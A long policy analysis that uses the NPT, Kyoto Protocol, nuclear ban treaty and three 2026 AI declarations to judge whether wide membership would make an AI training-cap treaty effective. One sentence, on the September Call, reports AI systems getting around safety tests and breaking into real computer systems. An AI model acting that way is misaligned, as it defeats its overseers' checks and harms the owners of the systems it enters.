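No frontier state has yet operated under an AI treaty, so the closest evidence comes from agreements on other subjects that required much of a few states and little of the rest. Two treaties on nuclear weapons and one on greenhouse gases fit that description. Governments also signed three texts on AI in 2026. The six agreements differ in what they require of the most powerful states, which partly explains which of those states joined.

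### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It allows the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) to keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that its nuclear facilities serve peaceful purposes. In return, it gets easier access to civilian nuclear technology.

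More than 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never did, and only North Korea has withdrawn. Most members had no weapons programme to give up. Roughly a hundred have so little nuclear material that the IAEA waives most routine inspections. Their position is much the same as that of a state with no chips to register would be under an AI treaty.

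The number of nuclear powers has stayed well below early forecasts. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the American think tank CSIS, cites President Kennedy's 1963 warning that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s. Four states had the bomb when he spoke and nine have it now, although dozens of others have the money and skills to build one. Kennedy's warning is a poor baseline for judging the treaty's effect, because alliances, expense and public opinion would have held some of those states back without any treaty.

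A few governments joined the NPT under pressure. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and Canada pushed Italy, Japan and South Korea to ratify it. South Korea, which was secretly working towards a weapon and wanted to buy a Canadian reactor, ratified in 1975. On the membership list, it looks the same as a state that had never considered building a bomb. Even in this case, the treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of the pressure, since the United States could have threatened its ally over the programme without mentioning the NPT.

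### Costs that came later

Iraq ratified before the treaty entered into force. In 1991, after the Gulf War, coalition forces found that it had run a covert weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. According to CSIS, Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Iraq may have been less than a year from its first test.

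The consequences for Iraq included the destruction of its nuclear facilities under IAEA supervision. Other members also faced new demands. Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's board affirmed that inspectors had to look for undeclared material as well as check what a state had declared. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. CSIS counts 133 countries that have concluded it. The protocol is voluntary, but a government that joined in 1970 expecting only visits to its declared reactors later came under pressure to accept much more.

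Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea also pursued nuclear weapons in secret while they were members. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 and let the IAEA verify this. Iran came under international sanctions. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and carried out its first test in 2006. Including Iraq, five of more than 190 members seriously tried to build a weapon while they belonged to the treaty, and no member has produced one while under its inspections.

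The NPT did not cause all the harm these states suffered. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, and did not need the treaty to do so. The IAEA had largely missed the Syrian site. The treaty's contribution is clearer in Iran, where IAEA reports from 2003 onwards described the programme in detail and gave other governments grounds for sanctions. The NPT has no enforcement mechanism of its own, but CSIS argues that it made secret programmes easier to find and stop, and probably deterred some governments from starting one. Such deterrence leaves no record because the programmes never began.

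### What Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated

Sceptics argue that most states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not want the bomb anyway, the same screening argument made about the IMF. Early statistical studies did little to settle this. Of 13 quantitative studies summarised by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, six found less proliferation among NPT members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

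Fuhrmann and Lupu then tried to correct for selection themselves in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they treated each country in each year as one observation and paired members with similar non-members, as Simmons and Hopkins had done for the IMF. They judged similarity by the estimated probability of ratifying and other measured variables, then ran a regression on the matched sample.

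The estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons is 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Per 1,000 country-years, that is about 67 with a weapons programme outside the treaty and 11 inside it, more than four-fifths fewer.

The main objection to the estimate is that matching can only use what researchers can measure, and governments that want a bomb have good reason to hide it. CSIS imagines one kind of country that never wanted weapons and joins gladly, and another that planned to build them but joins under pressure and is then hindered by inspections. A third kind joins under one government and regrets it under the next. All three would claim to be the first kind, and all appear in the data simply as members.

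A hypothetical calculation shows how much hidden sorting it would take to produce the whole gap. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and that countries that secretly want weapons pursue them in 40% of years and all others in 0.5%. Would-be proliferators must then make up about 16% of the non-members in the matched sample to produce a rate of 6.65%, and about 1.6% of the members to produce a rate of 1.14%. They would have to be almost ten times as common outside the treaty as inside it, among countries that look alike on everything measured. That is a lot of sorting, though not an impossible amount. Fuhrmann and Lupu's sensitivity tests also suggest that unmeasured differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding, according to CSIS.

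The data are also sparse. Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when secret programmes began and ended. If a sample contained 1,000 member-years, a rate of 1.14% would be based on about 11 years of pursuit. Discovering one more decade-long programme would almost double the rate.

CSIS considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can settle the question, because states weren't assigned membership at random and there is only one history to study. That seems right. The estimate makes it hard to argue that the NPT only attracted states that would have complied anyway, but it is much weaker evidence for the exact size of the effect.

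The estimate also does not apply to the average member. Many of the treaty's non-nuclear members have never had a reactor, so the effect must come mostly from the minority that could have built a bomb and had some reason to want one. Multiplying the 5.5-percentage-point difference by all of the roughly 185 non-nuclear members would wrongly imply that the treaty prevents ten weapons programmes in any given year.

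### A treaty that exempts the leaders

Most NPT members promised not to start something they were not already doing, as most members of an AI treaty would. But an AI treaty of this kind would restrict the leading states, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept their own arsenals under the NPT, which they drafted after China's 1964 nuclear test surprised them both. CSIS cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that attributes much of the treaty's Cold War record to collusion between the superpowers, each of which restrained its own allies.

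An AI treaty modeled on the NPT would let American and Chinese companies continue developing the most capable models and forbid everyone else from catching up. It would bind France as soon as Mistral came close to the frontier. A cap on large training runs would instead bind the United States and China first, so the NPT's success with second-tier states is weak evidence that the leaders would accept and obey a limit on themselves.

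The NPT does place one duty on its five nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Progress has been poor. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026, leaving those arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. The most recent NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), which carries a UN report.

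The exemption also made the NPT easier to enforce. The nuclear powers lost nothing under the rules for other states and wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small, so they were willing to use intelligence, sanctions and threats against states that cheated. Under an AI cap, the two states best able to punish cheating would also gain the most by cheating.

Finke suggests that governments accepted IAEA inspections, an unprecedented degree of outside control, partly because they believed nuclear war was a real danger. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at at least a third. Finke assumes that states negotiating an AI agreement would be about as worried. If they were less worried, they would probably settle for weaker inspections than the NPT's.

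### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for about 37 industrialised states and the European Community. Together, the targets amounted to a cut of roughly 5% below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, could join without a target.

Almost every state joined the Kyoto Protocol. Its parties are 191 states and the European Union, and more than 150 of those states had no emissions target in the first commitment period. Many of them stood to gain, because companies in rich countries could pay for emission cuts in poor ones and count them towards their own countries' targets. This brought investment to China in particular. Joining to receive money is even weaker evidence that a state is willing to make sacrifices than joining when nothing is required.

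Even a state with a target might not have to cut its emissions. The Kyoto Protocol required Russia and Ukraine only to keep their emissions at or below 1990 levels. Their heavy industry had collapsed along with the Soviet Union, so their emissions were far below those levels before the protocol took effect, and they could sell the difference to other states.

The United States, the largest emitter on the list, accounted for about 36% of the industrialised states' carbon dioxide in 1990 and would have had to cut its greenhouse-gas emissions 7% below that year's level. By 2000 they were roughly 14% above it, so meeting the target would have meant cutting them by almost a fifth. President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries and none for developing ones.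 President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Canada ratified it, missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew in 2012. Its government said staying in would have meant spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on emission credits.

After Canada left, the protocol was still nearly universal. Its membership had fallen by about half a percent, but it had lost one of the few states it required to change their behavior.

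The Senate would probably raise much the same objection to an AI treaty. In mid-2025, a cap at 10^26 FLOP would have bound American developers but not yet Chinese ones. A cap low enough to bind both countries from the start would remove that objection, but both would have to give up more.

### Emissions cut at home and moved abroad

States with Kyoto targets tended to be European, wealthy and already interested in climate policy, so comparing their emissions with everyone else's would exaggerate the protocol's effect. To address this, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which states would accept a Kyoto target. Governments were deciding whether to join the court at about the same time, and those that liked international commitments tended to accept both, but joining the court does not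 itself affect a country's emissions.

This is an instrumental-variable method. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

effect of a Kyoto target = (difference in emission changes between court members and others) / (difference in the share with Kyoto targets between court members and others)

Suppose that 80% of International Criminal Court members and 20% of other states accepted Kyoto targets, and that emissions fell by 4.2 percentage points more among court members. If court membership itself had no effect on emissions, the 4.2-point difference came from the extra 60% of members that had targets. A target would then cut emissions by 4.2 / 0.6, or 7%. These figures are hypothetical, but Aichele and Felbermayr found an effect of about 7% on domestic emissions.

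They also measured each country's carbon footprint, which includes emissions from making its imports and excludes those from making its exports. Kyoto targets did not lower footprints. On these estimates, a country that emitted 100 units at home and imported a net 10 would end up emitting 93 and importing about 17. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. The working-paper version, *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011), put the increase at 17 points.

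*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) found a similar pattern in trade between pairs of countries. It estimated that a country's binding commitments raised the carbon contained in its imports from countries without commitments by around 8%. Those imports also became about 3% more carbon-intensive, so most of the increase came from buying more goods rather than dirtier ones.

One weakness of the method is that court members differ from other states in ways that could affect emissions directly. Many are in Europe, while China and India, which both grew very fast in these years, are outside the court. China also joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001, just before most states with targets ratified Kyoto. From around then, those states' net imports of carbon rose from about 100 to about 600 megatonnes a year. Some of that rise would have happened without Kyoto,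 and a statistical model may not fully separate it from Kyoto's effect. The direction of the finding is therefore easier to believe than its size. A climate rule that covered only some countries changed where goods were made, which cancelled some or all of its benefit.

Under an AI treaty, a company could cancel a training run in a member state, which is like a domestic cut, or move it to a data centre elsewhere, which is like an import. Official compliance figures would look equally good in both cases. Moonshot's alleged use of chips in Thailand suggests that developers will train abroad when they can get the hardware there.

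A steel mill takes years to move, while a company can move an AI training run as soon as it finds a cluster to rent. But dozens of countries have steel mills, and only a few sites could host a run of 10^27 FLOP. If a treaty covered every country with such a site, developers would have almost nowhere else to go. A rule that applied to developers wherever they trained their models would also prevent companies that stayed in member states from avoiding the treaty by training abroad. The Kyoto Protocol counted emissions where they occurred and did nothing about the goods its members imported.

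Kyoto shows that wealthy states will sometimes accept a costly limit that their largest competitor refuses. European governments ratified it after the United States had pulled out. But their 7% cut in emissions, partly offset by imports, was a much smaller loss than giving up the next generation of AI models would be for the United States.

### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons resembles the imagined AI treaty more closely than the other two. It bans all members, without exemption, from developing, testing, producing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, whether or not they had any in 1967. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, an overview by the American non-profit NTI.

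When the nuclear weapons ban treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, the treaty had 75 members, and 26 more states had signed but not ratified it. Press reports often add the two together. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) gives the total of 101, just over half of the states that could join, and names the states that have not joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither have the NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence.

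The five NPT nuclear powers belong to that treaty, which lets them keep their weapons, but have not joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The ban's drafters knew these states would stay out, at least at first, but hoped the treaty would make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time, as earlier treaties had done with landmines.

The ban added very little for most members, because the NPT had already forbidden them to acquire nuclear weapons. Many also belong to regional treaties that keep such weapons out of Latin America, Africa, the South Pacific and elsewhere. These earlier promises are part of their baseline, as the EU's AI Act would be for European members of an AI treaty.

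South Africa presided over the 2026 conference and is the only member that ever built nuclear weapons, but it dismantled them voluntarily in about 1990, long before anyone drafted the ban. Its membership is a clear case of screening, because it reflects a choice South Africa had already made.

Members do take on some new work. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), a yearly review of the treaty, tracks duties to pass national laws, help victims of nuclear weapons, clean up contaminated land, assist other members and persuade more states to join. The conference ended on 4 December with a political declaration and nine decisions. One decision was to set up an international mechanism for helping victims, but governments postponed a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). These duties could benefit people who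 live near old test sites, but they do not restrict anyone's arsenal.

### Has the ban affected nuclear-armed states?

There is little sign that the ban has reduced the nuclear powers' arsenals. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the UN General Assembly told the conference that the number was likely to grow, allAfrica reports. Nobody has identified a warhead that a nuclear power gave up because of the treaty. This does not prove that the ban failed, because arsenals might have grown faster without it.

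Countries with something to lose also seem unlikely to join. *Will the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons affect nuclear deproliferation*, a study by the research group Rethink Priorities, examined 40 countries that do something the treaty forbids, such as owning or hosting nuclear weapons. Its forecast was very pessimistic about the chance that any of them would ratify the treaty and stop within 20 years.

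Supporters expect the treaty to work less directly. Sanders-Zakre and Shelden, two members of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argue in *One Year In* (2026) that the treaty strengthens norms against nuclear weapons and gives states a framework for eliminating them. They have campaigned for the ban. Norms are also hard to measure, so supporters can always say that the treaty's influence has not had time to show.

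Some evidence that the treaty has an effect comes from its opponents. In October 2020, shortly before the ban took effect, the American government wrote to states that had ratified it and urged them to withdraw. NTI notes that opponents call the treaty divisive and fear that it could undermine the NPT. This suggests that nuclear powers see the ban as politically damaging, but it does not show that the damage has changed any decision about weapons.

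An AI treaty without the United States and China would face the same difficulty, and it might have less time. The ban's supporters can wait decades for attitudes to change because nuclear weapons already exist and their owners have not used them in war since 1945. A treaty meant to stop a dangerous AI system has to work before anyone builds it. But frontier AI companies, unlike arms makers, sell to the public all over the world, so consumers, employees and foreign regulators could put pressure on OpenAI in ways that they cannot on a missile base.

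### Three AI initiatives in 2026

None of the AI texts that governments signed in 2026 contains a cap, but they show which states will sign a text that requires little of them.

| Initiative | States at launch | Frontier states among them | What the signatories agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 16 July | 29 | China | To set up an intergovernmental body in Shanghai |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 20, plus the European Commission | None | To urge companies and governments to test models, share incident reports and explore a new institution |
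| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November | 6, plus ten companies and four civil-society groups | None | To build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks |

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and no other country announced that it would join until the signing ceremony a year later. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports 10 African and 12 Asian founding members and also names Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus, Russia and Serbia. These add up to 28 rather than 29, so the Asian total may leave out China. China's foreign minister signed for Beijing, and the UN Secretary-General attended, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026).

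This is the only one of the three that creates an organisation with members. China says the organisation's purpose is to promote international cooperation and governance in AI. Neither report mentions a limit on training, a licensing requirement or inspections. Founding agreements of this kind usually commit members to contribute to a budget and attend meetings. China's signature therefore shows that it wants to lead an AI organisation, which was already clear, but not whether it would restrain its own developers.

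The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland started the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. It responds to recent cases in which AI systems got around safety tests and broke into real computer systems. Early reports differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), counts 22 leaders from 20 countries, and the names published with the text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), match this count. There are more leaders than countries because two are Finnish and one, Ursula von der Leyen, signed for the European Commission.

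A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21 countries plus the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, or one of the counts may be wrong. The Call remained open to other leaders, so any total needs a date. As of 22 September, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

France hosted the Paris Call seven weeks later. The official list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes five other states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. All five had signed the September Call. The Paris text remained open to new signatures. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not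 sign. China did not sign either.

### What the signatures commit anyone to

The September Call consists mostly of requests to others. It asks companies to submit models to mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to do their work. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. A government can sign the Call and do nothing without breaking a promise. Even full implementation would change little within a state such as Moldova, which has no frontier company to test.

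The Paris Call is worded more firmly. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluation and risk management, and agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that the competent national authorities have set or recognised. How much this requires depends on those authorities, and a company has nothing to comply with where they have set or recognised no standard.

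Official copies of the declaration differ on verification. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Élysée, the French president's office, lists verification among the areas where results are urgent, alongside transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Canadian copy leaves it out. The omission has no legal consequence because the declaration binds nobody, but in a treaty it could determine whether inspectors are allowed in.

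OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, although their home government did not. These companies matter more to frontier AI than any of the six states that signed. They promised outside testing and ways to shut down their models, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. A company that considers a model safe enough can therefore train a larger one.

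Even the companies' promises may add little to what they would have done anyway. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had already agreed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks and define risks they would not accept. The Paris Call would constrain these five only where it went further, for example if the common reporting format required them to publish results they would otherwise have kept private. An observer could check this in a year or two by comparing what they publish with what they published before.

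A state's signature on any of the three texts is not evidence that it would accept a cap or a licensing duty. At most, it shows that the government is willing to be associated with the subject, or with the country promoting it. Some signatories may well want more. Norway and Finland put effort into the September Call, and a government that organises a campaign probably cares more about its aims than one that adds its name at the end. But the Call gives these two governments no way to prove that they would accept more.

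### Low cost does not guarantee joining

Nearly every state joined the NPT and Kyoto, as one might expect when joining carries no burden, but the other agreements drew fewer. The September Call had the support of about 10% of UN members at launch, the Shanghai organisation 15% and the Paris Call 3%.

Some states did not sign even though they had almost nothing to lose. Only eight of the EU's 27 members had a leader on the September list. The other 19, including Italy, Poland and Sweden, already apply an AI Act that requires much of what the Call recommends. They may have thought von der Leyen's signature covered them. Among states in the chip supply chain, the Netherlands signed but Japan did not. Google and Meta made the same commitments in Seoul as OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not sign in Paris.

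Timing explains part of this. A list from launch day mostly shows whom the organisers approached and who answered quickly, while the NPT has been open for more than half a century. But the nuclear ban has had nine years, and nearly half the eligible states still have not signed it. If Rethink Priorities' 40 countries are all among the non-signatories, more than 50 other states do nothing the ban forbids and still have not signed.

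Diplomatic concerns probably explain more. A state with no weapons and no AI companies can still worry about offending a state that has them. Palau, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia are useful to compare because none has nuclear weapons and all three have close agreements with the United States, which is responsible for their defence. Palau has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, are undecided, and Micronesia is the only state in Oceania that opposes the treaty, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). Similarly, a government that depends on American chips might hesitate to join a Chinese-led AI organisation even if membership required nothing of it.

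These refusals show that joining is a real choice, even for states with little at stake, but they do not make joining better evidence that a treaty will constrain anyone. If a state that dislikes taking sides is equally unlikely to join whether or not it expects enforcement, an observer who sees it join learns which large state its government would rather please, but nothing about enforcement.

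## What wide membership can achieve when joining is cheap

When a state gives up little by joining an AI treaty, its membership is weak evidence that it is committed to the treaty's aims. But if many such states join and comply, they could deprive developers of places to escape a cap, reassure the frontier states, and give the treaty more economic weight and authority.

The benefits of wide membership depend on what members do once keeping the promise requires them to give something up. Until then, states can join whether or not they will keep it, so the number of members can't show how useful their membership will be.

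### Moving a training run abroad

If the United States and China cap training on their own territory and no other state joins, a developer that wants to exceed the cap could look for a site abroad. It would need chips, power, staff and permission there. The table gives the hardware needed for a 90-day run at the H100 training speed assumed earlier.

| Size of run | H100s | Power | Price of the chips |
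|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | $1 billion |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | $10 billion |

Renting the chips for the run would cost roughly a tenth as much as buying them. The smaller run would need about 3% of Malaysia's current data-centre capacity and the larger one about a third, though not all of that capacity holds AI chips. Few places could host much larger runs. Belfield thought in 2024 that the largest run of 2030 might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Relocation is therefore a bigger problem for a low cap than for a high one.

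The staff might not have to move, because engineers can control a training run remotely. The White House official who accused Moonshot of training in Thailand said it had used a cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips. According to 财经, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model came close to the best American models in several tests and beat some of them. If the accusation is true, a company can train competitive models in a non-frontier state while its engineers stay in their own country.

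If the cap applied to companies wherever they trained, a developer would have to move its headquarters and researchers as well to escape it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, worries that even a few such moves could matter because so few people can advance frontier AI. The draft would forbid members' citizens and companies from funding, hosting or teaching banned research anywhere. Researchers who moved to a non-member state to continue such research would risk arrest.

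A developer would also need permission from the host government, and usually from the United States, which controls exports of the best chips. Companies reacted quickly to a new limit in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that Chinese developers were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad before the American rule on remote access came out. The US export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia then told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments.

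Malaysia and Thailand did not have to join anything for this to happen, but a host's promise can still add to American export controls, because those controls target China. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access rule covers customers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and the new licence requirement for shipments to Southeast Asia exempts qualifying American buyers. An American developer trying to escape an American cap could therefore get past both rules. The United States could close these gaps, but chips already in Johor or Abu Dhabi would stay there. MIRI expects such chips to wear out or become obsolete, which takes years.

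A non-frontier member's promise to refuse runs above the cap becomes a binding duty when a developer wants to do such a run in its territory, a site there could handle it, and the government would have allowed it outside the treaty. The United Arab Emirates could reach that point if OpenAI asked to do a very large run in Abu Dhabi, while Chad may never reach it.

The frontier states' choices also matter, because developers have little reason to leave a country that does not limit them. In the earlier hypothetical, American and Chinese developers would do 25 runs above the cap each year. Suppose developers would move ten of those runs to six other states with suitable sites once both countries enforced the cap.

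| Who joins and complies | Runs prevented per year |
|---|---|
| The United States and China only | 15 |
| The United States, China and all six hosts | 25 |
| The United States, China and five hosts, if the sixth has room for all ten runs | 15 |
| All six hosts, but neither frontier state | 0 |

The hosts' accession makes a difference of ten runs a year, but only if the frontier states have joined. Accession by the other 185 states makes no difference in any row.

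The third row also shows why a host might break its promise. Each state that refuses leaves the developer with fewer alternatives, so the last willing host can charge the most. Wen (2026) writes in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that Southeast Asia has attracted data centres partly by professing neutrality and doing business with both Washington and Beijing. Garcia Herrero (2026) reports in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese companies dominate the region's market for rented computing power. The region's governments would therefore find such customers hard to turn away.

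### Reassuring the frontier states

The United States and China may refuse a cap if they think a third state could overtake them while they hold back. If the next developer caught up within a couple of years, as Scher and colleagues expect, a ten-year halt by the two powers alone would give it about eight years to move ahead.

Scher and colleagues want the treaty to cover every country. They expect nearly all states to follow if the United States and China lead, because the two have so much political influence and are ahead in AI. Some governments would join because they had come to fear superintelligence themselves. Others would want security or access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and sanctions might persuade some of the rest. MIRI adds that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

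This is a plausible account of how two frontier states could bring in everyone else, but it does not explain how a treaty could start without them. A treaty with 191 members but neither frontier state would lack the trade, technology and political influence that are supposed to attract other states.

Only a few states could plausibly overtake the leaders, so reassurance depends on those few. Suppose there are five such states, each with an independent chance p of overtaking the leaders during the halt. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^5.

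| Status of the five states | Chance for each | Chance that at least one overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the treaty | 5% | 23% |
| Members, without inspections | 4% | 18% |
| Members, with inspections | 1% | 5% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why a signature may not be enough. A frontier government willing to accept a 10% risk would agree to the cap only in the last case. Membership helps mainly because it gives inspectors a legal right to enter.

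Harmless states can also make a small contribution by joining. MIRI points out that members have to monitor every country outside the treaty, including those that turn out to pose no threat. Each new member would therefore leave one fewer country to watch from outside. The monitoring burden is heaviest at the start, when there are many countries to watch and few members to share the work, and this could deter small states from joining. MIRI suggests that the United States, China and other large economies do most of the early monitoring.

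The two powers might get much of this reassurance by controlling chips, without anyone's promise. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use nuclear goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. MIRI itself argues that a treaty could work without complete adoption if its members controlled chip production and large clusters. That would require the United States, China and perhaps a handful of supplier and host countries.

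Chip controls do less to stop people from developing better algorithms. Researchers in a non-member state could gradually reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model, although MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years to overcome the members' advantage. Wide membership helps guard against that possibility, and it becomes more valuable as training becomes more efficient.

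### Certifying states and closing markets

Non-frontier states have one source of power that doesn't depend on having chips or researchers, which is that their citizens and companies buy AI products. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to use it. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Leading AI states set up domestic regulators and help other states to do the same.
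2. States create an International AI Organization to write minimum standards. One version would require licences for models trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.
3. The organisation audits each state, not each company. It certifies the state if its laws meet the standards and its regulator can enforce them.
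4. Certified states ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to those states.
5. After some time, having these trade bans in domestic law becomes a condition of certification.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports. ICAO cannot close a state's airspace, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from flying to the United States if the country falls short of ICAO's standards. Airlines want to reach American airports, so their governments have a strong reason to meet those standards.

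The fifth step addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each government would like others to bear the cost of punishing a violator. If the ban is already in every member's law, punishment happens by default, and governments have to act to prevent it. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties enforced through trade or finance are more likely to achieve their aims. This may partly be selection again, because governments probably write trade penalties into treaties they already intend to enforce.

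It is much less clear whether importers could bear the cost. Suppose a country pays American AI companies $1 billion a year for products that are worth $5 billion to its users, and the best certified substitute would be worth $3 billion at the same price. Excluding the American products would cost the country $2 billion a year, while the companies would lose at most $1 billion in sales there. If fifty such countries acted together, the companies could lose $50 billion a year, a substantial loss, but each country would still lose more than the companies lost in sales there.

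The threat of exclusion becomes credible when importers have a good substitute. If the substitute in the same example were worth $4.8 billion, exclusion would cost the importer only $200 million. If both frontier states were outside the system, importers would have to rely on developers such as Mistral. If China were certified and the United States were not, importers could switch to Chinese models, which trail the American ones by months. Market pressure is therefore more likely to bring in the second frontier state than the first.

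The United States could also retaliate by cutting off its chips, which many importing countries depend on. Nvidia's suspension of shipments suggests that this supply can stop quickly. Countries that make chips or chip-making machines could threaten to cut off the United States in turn, but at a very high cost to their own companies.

A ban on imported AI would also be hard to apply. Anyone can download a model without it passing through customs, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Taken literally, a rule about AI anywhere in a product's supply chain would cover a car whose engineers had used an uncertified model to write its software, which nobody could detect by inspecting the car. Forestry certifiers deal with a similar problem by checking every trader who handles the wood on its way to the buyer, but doing this for software would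 be a huge task.

An importer could instead set conditions on how a product behaves. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, suggests that middle powers could admit AI agents to their markets only if the agents comply with certain standards. It mainly proposes designing agents to refuse instructions that would break a chosen treaty. A regulator could test an agent for this, but testing would not show how much compute was used to train the underlying model. Such a rule also would not cover a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

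Certification also needs rules that an auditor can compare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these governments mostly regulate the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, 15 rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces, and only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical trigger. The other 18 of the 20 jurisdictions would need new rules to license models above 10^24 FLOP.

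Certification could require little of a state with no AI industry. Trager and colleagues would let the organisation monitor companies on the state's behalf, while the state remained responsible for penalties. The audit would then show that the state had a law and access to competent inspectors, but not whether the government would punish a large developer, because the state would have no large developers.

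Members might avoid enforcement once it became expensive. A government could delay its import ban, define the banned products narrowly or ignore downloads. Under the fifth step, the others should then withdraw its certification and stop buying its AI products too. That may work against a small state, but cutting off Japan or the European Union would hurt everyone. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a few key markets could set off a cascade that ends the enforcement requirement or the whole agreement.

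### Promising before there is an industry

States may accept a limit more easily before they have companies it would hurt. In 2021, before Malaysia's data-centre boom, a promise to refuse very large training runs would have upset few people there. Today banks, landowners, builders and foreign customers would have reasons to object.

MIRI expects AI companies in non-member states to lobby against joining, because they could earn enormous profits by pushing close to superintelligence while most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people. Responsible companies elsewhere might then oppose the treaty for fear of competing with them. Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting because chips are spreading and becoming harder to track, and because governments may start to build large secret AI facilities, which probably do not exist yet.

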